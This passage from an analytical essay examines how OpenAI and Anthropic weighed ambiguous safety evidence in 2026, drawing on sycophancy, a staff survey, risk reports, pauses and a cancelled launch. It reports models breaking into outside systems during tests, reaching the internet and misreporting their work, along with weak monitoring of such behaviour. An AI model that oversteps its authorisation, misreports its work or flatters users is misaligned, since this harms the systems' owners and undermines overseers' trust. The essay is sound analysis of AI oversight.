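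OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but released it because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later said was "the wrong call". Staff monitored early use for two days and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

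Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight. The people deciding had two sets of measurements that favored release, and testers who felt uneasy but couldn't say exactly why. Testers probably often dislike something about a new model that turns out not to matter, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. OpenAI also expected the update to be subtle, and it was easy to reverse. A team with no commercial motive could have made the same decision.

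But the user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. If people reward flattery, flattery raises a model's score in such a trial. The good result was therefore no reason to dismiss the testers' doubts.

If commercial pressure played a part, it probably acted through the choice of measure. User trials show how much people like and use a product, which is also what earns a company money. A team that relies on them will tend to pick the version that sells, even if nobody is thinking about sales. OpenAI's review mentions no rival, revenue target or deadline, and the company had not announced the update in advance, so it could have delayed the release without embarrassment. The record is at least as consistent with too much trust in numbers as with commercial pressure, and it can't rule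 out either.

OpenAI then changed its process. The tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception had been used more to track progress. OpenAI promised to let such behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to publish the known limitations of even small updates. The promise about qualitative evidence matters most because it means a tester with a concern but no numbers could stop a launch, which Boisjoly could not do the evening before Challenger flew.

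### Opus 4.6 and the work of a junior researcher

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds concerned AI that can do AI research. Opus 4.6 would have crossed it if the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The fear is that such models would speed up the development of their successors, leaving people less time to check each one.

The model scored so highly on Anthropic's automated tests that they could no longer show whether it was above or below the threshold. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the system card's admission that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations". Staff estimates of how much more productive the model made them ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work done.

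Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

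Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had grown more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no.

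Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating research. It released the model on 5 February, and in its Risk Report later that month called the risk of a catastrophe from such automation very low. As a precaution, it also prepared a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which its policy required only for models above the automation threshold. That report came out on 10 February, so outsiders could not use it to object before the release.

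In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing level of protection, but that the company's system for deciding this "has broken down". He added that every other company's system was worse.

METR's more specific criticism was that an answer of "less than 50%" could mean anything from 0% to 50%. The survey results would have been the same whether all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Under the 10% release limit used earlier as an example, the company would hold the model in the first case and release it in the second.

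The survey's wording was also leading. Its title included the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the table with the main question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR doubted that staff could estimate such things accurately anyway, because people in its own trials had badly misjudged AI's effect on their work. Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. If models ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously without anyone being fully replaced.

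METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own evaluations and months of public use with no credible account of the model automating any field of research. NASA was also reassured by a lack of accidents, but a shuttle could return safely many times with a bad joint. METR's inference is sounder because many customers would have wanted a model that could replace a researcher, and some would probably have reported finding one.

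Anthropic has a good defence. When tests stop being informative, asking the people who use the model every day is a sensible next step, and five people misreading a complicated question is not surprising. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think anyone had been pushed hard. Anthropic itself disclosed that five people had first answered differently, and warned that such judgements would become "substantially more ambiguous".

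However, the survey's title, the label on the table, the follow-up and the miscount all made the model look safer. If carelessness were equally likely to push each of them either way, all four would point towards safety only about 6% of the time. That figure overstates the case for bias, because METR was looking for reasons why the risk might be higher, and one person may have written both the title and the label. Staff who expected the model to fall short, without wanting it to, might also have worded the survey in the same way and questioned only the answers that surprised them. The record shows that the process was slanted, but not whether the cause was expectation or desire. Both may have contributed at a company that acknowledged time pressure in the testing in its system card.

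By August, Anthropic had become noticeably less convinced that the risk from automated research was low, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

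METR could also compare Anthropic's public statement in August with its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up in research at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. Even full access would not have settled the number because, according to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

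### The claim that misalignment risk was low

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covered the models it had by 15 July and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February and thought the evidence might still support that rating.

Anthropic divided its argument into eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of disaster if something did go wrong. It gave four reasons for thinking it had not missed severe misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to cause trouble, the way it had trained these models, and its tests of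 them. It thought two of these reasons were only strong enough to show that such misalignment was "somewhat unlikely".

Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 20% probability that a model is misaligned. Four independent arguments that each cut the odds by two-thirds would lower that to 0.3%. If all four depend on the same ability to recognise misalignment, they may be worth little more than one argument, which would leave the probability at about 8%. Some dependence is likely here, because earlier models are reassuring only if they were well aligned, and Anthropic had judged those models with similar tests.

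In October, three METR researchers reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

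The reviewers described their review as "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Other disclosures supported their doubts about detection. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Evidence of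 the January incident therefore existed before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, but nobody at the company recognised it for about seven months.

Those incidents were ambiguous because testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints, which Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

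The August report also disclosed problems with Anthropic's safeguards. ai.rud.is noted that a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* listed further admissions, including that Anthropic had let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored and had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. Such grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

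A company set on a flattering result would probably not have published all this. Anthropic raised its risk rating about three months before its shares began trading. Amodei has also listed decisions that cost the company money, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial. These decisions show that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but they can't show how it weighed the evidence about misalignment.

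The weak reasoning may also reflect the state of the science. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether training has made a model well behaved or has taught it to do well on tests of behaviour. If the state of the science is the reason, even a developer with no rivals or investors would have struggled to write a convincing report.

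However, such a developer could have reported that it did not know how likely misalignment was, and based its case on the models' limited abilities. METR's reviewers, who had no model to sell, took roughly that position. They agreed with Anthropic on the rating but not on how much Anthropic had shown about misalignment. If pressure affected the report, it probably affected the claims about misalignment. But Anthropic's staff knew their models and training much better than the reviewers did, which could justify some extra confidence, so it is unclear whether pressure played a part.

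### How a sound conclusion can rest on weak reasons

Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned, is capable enough to cause one, and gets past the safeguards. The risk is low if any one of these is unlikely, so two people can agree on the total while disagreeing about nearly everything else. In this made-up example, an optimist and a sceptic agree that the current model has only a 1% chance of being capable enough:

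| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that it would get past the safeguards | 10% | 50% |
| Risk now, if the chance that it is capable enough is 1% | 0.005% | 0.25% |
| Risk later, if that chance rises to 50% | 0.25% | 12.5% |

Both the optimist and the sceptic would call today's risk low. When a more capable model arrives, the optimist's estimate is still 0.25%, but the sceptic's has risen to 12.5%. How long a conclusion of low risk remains valid depends on the reasons for it. Limited capability is the least durable of the three reasons, because a frontier developer's main aim is to build more capable models.

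A method can also give the right answer without being a strong test. Suppose Anthropic's risk assessment method would give a "low" rating to 95% of developers whose risk is low, but also to 70% of those whose risk is high. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of high risk should lower that only to about 16% after seeing a "low" rating. The reviewers' doubt that the method would detect a higher risk therefore matters, even though they accepted the rating. If Anthropic applied the same method to a more dangerous model next year, it might well rate the risk as low again.

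### The six questions, case by case

| Question | GPT-4o update | Opus 4.6 threshold | Misalignment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the standard written first? | Yes, OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test measured it | The threshold was, but METR describes no passing score for the survey | Partly, since February's report had used similar ratings |
| 2. Did the developer accept a warning because nothing had gone wrong? | No sign of this | No sign of this | Possibly, since one argument relied on experience with earlier models |
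| 3. Who had to prove their case? | The testers who had doubts | Anthropic, formally, but staff who gave alarming answers had to explain them | Anthropic, though it accepted weak proof |
| 4. Was there an untested assumption? | That users' approval meant good behaviour | That staff could judge what better tools would let the model do | That its methods would reveal misalignment |
| 5. Did welcome and unwelcome results get equal scrutiny? | No | No | Only partly, though it raised its own rating |
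| 6. Could a bad result have changed the date? | Probably | Unclear | Not the start of internal use, which came before the report |

The answers to question 5 are the most damaging evidence in the Opus 4.6 case, because Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers were inconvenient. If any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. Asking all 16 to explain their answers would have taken perhaps a few more hours.

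Question 6 is hardest to answer for the same model. Anthropic had a serious alternative to releasing the model. It could have treated it as over the threshold until better evidence arrived, and its sabotage report was a partial step towards that. But the published record doesn't show whether anyone proposed waiting, or what would have persuaded the people in charge to do so.

All three cases came to light with the companies' help, so they may not be typical. OpenAI explained its mistake after users had noticed it, but the public would see no such obvious sign if a model slightly improved a terrorist's chances. Anthropic published the awkward first answers to its survey and gave METR documents it could have kept private. A developer that published only its conclusion would have given reviewers much less to criticise, and might therefore look more careful. Companies may also be open mainly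 about decisions they expect to be able to defend. Three cases chosen this way can't show how often pressure changes a decision, and the number of faults outsiders have found at a company depends partly on how much it lets them see.

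## Models paused, delayed or cancelled

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back, sometimes losing money or time, which is some evidence that commercial pressure does not always decide how developers read unclear evidence. But several of these decisions followed public incidents or clear failures that almost any company would have acted on, so they are weaker evidence of how developers handle ambiguous results.

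### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of alarming test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A model with that capability can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it planned to delay the release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of its own model's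 capabilities.

This decision is good evidence because the warning was ambiguous. OpenAI had preliminary test results and expert opinions, but nobody had shown that Astra met the definition. The company put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed.

On 18 August OpenAI reported a separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI later explained that the pause followed a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, during a test. Because the break-in was public and left little to interpret, the pause is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's judgement than the Astra decision. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what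 the model could do.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had treated the unwelcome evidence fairly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, which would have been a reasonable basis for discounting the score. Instead, it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unreported flaws.

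OpenAI released Astra two days after that announcement. The August finding could therefore have delayed the release by at most four weeks, and possibly less, since OpenAI had not announced a launch date.

At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. This restriction affected sales of defensive cybersecurity, which Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw as a critical revenue stream. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would get in the way of some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But on 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity agents, so it may have postponed some cybersecurity sales rather than lost them.

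Nick Mo, the head of a security company, did not think that holding back was useful. Quoted in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026), he said that open-weight models, which anyone can download, already had similar abilities. By his reasoning, limiting legitimate customers only made defence harder. But Mo spoke before OpenAI had published Astra's results, so he could not have known how it compared with those models.

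### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI's argument that Astra was safe enough to release was weaker than its argument that Astra was dangerous. The company concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A year earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected that this phrase "doesn't really say anything", because it would fit any level of danger.

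Most of the figures behind the conclusion were comparisons between Astra and its predecessor, Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra was also more dangerous, so it needed better safeguards than Sol just to keep the risk the same. About one in twelve of the trick requests still got past Astra's refusals, and OpenAI relied on other safeguards to stop those.

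Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the test based on Hugging Face related to the model's training. It also added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it qualified some of the most reassuring evidence only after releasing the model.

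The system card also reports that OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical ability in biology and added three new ones. Astra scored below the threshold on all four of the resulting tests. It came closest on a test of predicting how well modified viruses would assemble, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Replacing tests around the time of a release raises question 1, whether the standard came before the result. In this case the change looks harmless. OpenAI said it had been working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, and Astra scored 0% on one of the retired tests, so dropping that test did not help it pass. But the new thresholds are preliminary, and OpenAI based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The remaining question is whether OpenAI set those thresholds before it saw Astra's scores.

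### Whether the new framework came first

OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but it released Astra without first publishing that update. Its 1 September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

That version has a firmer rule about development. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI doesn't have to publish those safeguards in a new framework, so it can argue that it complied by setting stricter requirements in August. But some work on Astra continued after 7 August. On 28 August, four days before announcing that the model was Critical, OpenAI also restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Whether this broke the rule depends on when OpenAI settled on a Critical standard, and outsiders can't tell that from its announcements.

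OpenAI had only expected to make the update, so missing it is a small departure. If OpenAI kept releasing Critical models under a document written before it had any, that would be a better example of normalization of deviance.

### The September pause

On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training reached the public internet, although the company had meant to keep it offline. OpenAI stopped that training run, and on 25 September it announced that it was also pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI dates the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October.

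OpenAI's explanation bears on question 4, about untested assumptions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes its admission that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". When that assumption failed, OpenAI stopped the run where the fault appeared and the other work that depended on the assumption. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this even though it considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. Boeing, by contrast, kept relying on its assumption about pilots' reaction times after a test had cast doubt on it.

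The evidence was clear because OpenAI knew that the model had reached the internet. The company had another reason to be seen to act. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI lost research time during the pause, but ChatGPT and the services it sells to other companies kept running.

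OpenAI had said it would resume training "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, which left the decision entirely to the company. On 23 October, about three weeks after the pause ended, it announced that training had restarted, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An outsider who doubted the new safeguards would have had little chance to object before training resumed.

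### A cancelled launch and a withdrawn research model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October to power ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal revealed that the company had cancelled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done.

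This cancellation is probably the strongest evidence that OpenAI acts on unwelcome results. By Jain's account, the model came close to the standard, and it had improvements the company could have sold. No public incident involving the model forced the decision. OpenAI also could have postponed the launch and looked for a more favourable test, but it cancelled instead.

This decision is limited evidence of restraint, for two reasons. Outsiders don't know exactly where the bar was, so they can't tell whether "didn't quite" was an understatement. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, as well as a safety one, because the faults would have made it a worse product. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A model that pleased customers but was dangerous to everyone else would be a harder test of restraint.

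OpenAI continued to release other products. It had added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card on 22 September. On 29 September, the day after news of the cancellation broke, it added dots, always-on agents that run on the original GPT-6 Astra. Using the earlier model was sensible, because exceeding its authorisation is an especially serious fault in an agent that works all day with little supervision. But it also meant the cancellation did not stop OpenAI from launching a major product. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December, so customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for an upgrade.

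OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model the company had trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The limited number of staff using it saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. It trusted what people had seen over tests that had found nothing, which it had not done with the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI seems to have learned from that update, although an agent's failures are easier to describe than a feeling that a chatbot is slightly off.

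### What Anthropic held back

For months Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities, to selected organisations, which cost it revenue.

A restricted release is easier for a developer to accept than a cancellation because approved organisations can still use the model and report problems. It can also become part of the business, as with Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers to approved organisations alongside Fable 5.2. The original restriction is still good evidence that Anthropic will give up months of general sales. It is weaker evidence of how the company interprets borderline results, because people disagree more about what attackers would do with such a model than about whether it is capable.

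Anthropic made further changes after its own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. According to 北京商报, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, froze the configuration of some training environments, and paused non-essential training. Moving that many engineers would slow product development at most companies. The pause in training is harder to evaluate, since Anthropic decided which training was essential.

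### The calls to slow down

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for the industry to slow development of its most advanced systems, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported him. An executive can sincerely want an industry-wide slowdown and still think that stopping alone would achieve little, as several of the racing models described earlier would predict. The US government was not ready to help, and Condon quotes President Trump as saying that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

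A company gives up little by making such a call unless it also changes what it does. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a launch the same month, but the September incident and the failed tests are enough to explain those decisions without any change of outlook. Anthropic's major releases were no further apart that autumn than they had been the previous winter.

When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, its shares had been trading for 11 days, so the pause could not reduce the money it had already raised by selling them. Announcing the same pause in October, while investors were still deciding whether to buy, would have been a larger commercial risk. The need for a pause may have become clear only in November, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic delayed the decision.

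### Doubts among staff

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

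Employees at both companies have a financial interest in their company's success, so their alarm is more credible than a competitor's. But "many" could mean a few dozen people among thousands, and the most worried employees are the most likely to talk to a reporter.

The companies in the report had not released these models, which suggests that bad results do restrain them. But the employees, who know more than outsiders about how such decisions are made, feared that this restraint would not last. Anthropic's pause six days later is more consistent with restraint than with the employees' fear, though it does not show whether staff pressure caused the pause.

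### Comparing the stops

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | How clear the warning was | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a long-running model from staff, by July | Failures that its tests had missed | Fairly clear | Internal use of the model |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, after the July incident | The Hugging Face break-in | Clear and public | Research time |
| OpenAI slows Astra, August | Preliminary tests and expert opinion | Ambiguous | Up to four weeks, and some cyber sales |
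| OpenAI pauses work on its top models, September | A model reached the internet | Clear | Up to 11 days of research |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Its own safety tests | Close to the standard | An upgrade, for up to two months |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Strong cyber abilities | Clear ability, uncertain harm | Months of general sales |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, November | Safeguards lagging behind its models | Hard for outsiders to judge | Not yet known |

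Only the Astra decision and the GPT-6.1 cancellation show a developer acting on a close or ambiguous safety result, so they deserve much more weight than the other cases. Suppose a careful developer would stop after 70% of ambiguous warnings and a careless one after 20%, while both would almost always stop after a public break-in. An observer who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless should be 78% confident that it was careful after seeing it stop on an ambiguous warning. If it stopped after a break-in instead, the observer should remain almost as undecided as before.

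OpenAI made both of those decisions within three months of a humiliating incident. NASA also became much more cautious after the Challenger disaster. OpenAI may have changed permanently, or it may have been careful because it was under public scrutiny. Its decisions after a year without a serious public incident would be better evidence of which is true.

Outsiders also see only some of the decisions. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 cancellation after a newspaper reported it, so companies may have cancelled other models without revealing it. But a company has even less reason to reveal that it received an ambiguous warning and released the model anyway. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often developers resist pressure by counting pauses, delays and cancellations, because they don't know how many warnings the developers received.

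### Whether companies profit from warnings

Some critics suspect that developers overstate the danger of their models. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that large American companies are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

A warning could benefit a company commercially in two ways. First, it can advertise the model. A company announcing that its model can break into well-protected systems is also telling security teams how good the model is, and OpenAI was courting those customers when it rated Astra Critical. Second, a warning can lead to rules that hurt competitors. Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to impose security requirements on both developers and services that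 host and run models, which would include services offering cheap Chinese models.

If the critics are right, a developer would be tempted to exaggerate what its model can do and play down how badly it behaves. On 1 September, OpenAI announced Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability and as "our most aligned model to date", which fits that pattern because both claims would help to sell the model.

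But OpenAI gained no obvious commercial advantage from disclosing that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work, or from publishing evidence that Astra could evade its monitors. Its claims about Astra's abilities were also partly checkable, because it was reporting the two new software flaws to the software's maintainers. Axios reported that Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considered OpenAI's August pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. The rules that OpenAI proposed would also apply to OpenAI.

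A commercial motive doesn't make a warning or a reassuring test result false. The accusation that a warning is commercially motivated is most plausible when the warning describes only what a model can do and the company loses nothing by issuing it. It is least plausible when the company admits that its model behaved badly and gives up sales or research time as a result.

Another complaint is that developers haven't taken their own warnings seriously enough. Muncaster quotes John Strand, who owns a security firm, as saying that these companies had told everyone else more than a year earlier to adopt safeguards, "and they didn't do it themselves". If a company believes its own warnings, it should apply them first to the models its staff use. OpenAI's pauses in August and September covered internal work. Anthropic's pause in November covered general release, so it does not by itself limit what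 the company does internally with its strongest models.

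## Ways to protect the reading of evidence from pressure

A developer can decide in advance how it will respond to each test result, assign people to challenge its safety case, let outsiders examine its evidence, or agree on limits with its rivals. Shared limits would reduce the pressure itself, while the other remedies make it harder for pressure to change a decision. NASA tried some remedies of this kind after the loss of the shuttle Challenger, and the loss of Columbia 17 years later is good evidence of how long they last.

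### Deciding in advance what each result will lead to

Most safety frameworks name a threshold, but they rarely fix how often staff may repeat a test or what happens if a test stops being useful. A fuller rule for cyberattacks might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | Specialists give the nearly finished model its best tools and 20 practice networks it has never seen. They do this three times, with new networks each time. |
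| Limit | The model fails a run if it breaks into four or more networks without help. |
| Action | If it fails two of the three runs, the company postpones the launch and restricts the model to named staff until new safeguards pass a separate test. |
| Retests | The company may run one more set of three, but only if staff have changed the model or an outside reviewer has found a fault in the test. A fault also cancels a pass. |
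| Publication | The company publishes the result of every run. |
| Changes | A stricter version of the rule applies immediately. A weaker one applies only to models that nobody has started testing. |

Each retest gives a dangerous model another chance to pass. In the earlier example, a dangerous model that passed a single run 20% of the time had a 49% chance of passing at least one run in three. Requiring two passes out of three cuts that to 10%, while a safe model that passes 80% of single runs still gets through 90% of the time. A second set of three runs would raise the dangerous model's chance to 20%, so the rule allows a retest only when something has changed. Using new networks makes the runs more independent, but it can't correct a flaw that affects every run.

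A rule like this answers question 1 because the standard comes before the result, and question 6 because a bad result automatically moves the date. It also helps with question 5 because a fault in the test counts equally against good and bad results.

The best evidence for such rules comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. The declarations probably explain only part of the drop, because ordinary care also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

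Anthropic adopted a much simpler advance rule on 30 November. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Following the rule doesn't require interpreting a test, and the rule covers a use of the model inside the company, which a rule tied to the launch date would not. But a waiting period only provides time, and staff who find something alarming during it still need to know what should happen next.

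Rules set in advance fail most obviously when a company rewrites them. Companies should still change rules they find outdated. OpenAI found its rules outdated in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The last line of the table allows such changes but prevents a company from using them to pass a model that is about to fail.

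Tests also go out of date, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.6. After staff discovered new failures in its long-running model, OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do. A good rule therefore needs a default for when a test stops working. One option is to treat the model as over the limit, which would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed (question 3) and give the company a strong incentive to build a better test.

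### Assigning people to find the flaws

The challengers that Barrett and colleagues recommend would search a safety case for "defeaters", reasons part of the argument might be wrong. The developer would then have to change the system or the argument, or show that the doubt is mistaken. If the developer claims that a model can't help attackers, a challenger might ask whether the testers gave the model good enough tools.

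This mainly addresses untested assumptions, the subject of question 4. A challenger at Boeing with access to the test records could have asked what the test pilot's slow reaction meant for the analysis of MCAS.

No trials seem to show that adversarial review makes AI safety cases less biased, so the evidence has to come from psychology. Negotiators who listed weaknesses in their own case made much less biased predictions. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave conflicting studies of the death penalty to people with strong views on it. Asking them to be fair did not help, but asking whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias.

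Those people were questioning their own views, whereas a safety case would usually have a separate critic. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more and better solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. So a developer should give the job to people who already have doubts, if it has such people. If it doesn't, an assigned critic may still become a sincere one, as Spamann's law students did. That critic could then exaggerate the danger, so somebody else should make the final decision.

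Companies can easily turn such a review into a formality. At Anthropic, a separate team criticised the report on what Opus 4.6 could do, but METR raised the objection to the miscounted survey answer. It isn't public whether the internal critics saw the survey.

Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts partly by how much work they would take to resolve. That is efficient, but a team with a launch date could resolve the easy doubts and never reach the one that needs the most work. They also point out that frontier AI, unlike car electronics or aircraft software, has no accepted standard for how much assurance is enough. A developer can therefore declare that it has answered its critics whenever it likes. Publishing the unresolved doubts with the system card would make this harder.

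### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argued in September 2026 that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She wrote that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so an outsider who checks and endorses one adds little. She would rather investigators form their own hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence, and let readers draw their own conclusions.

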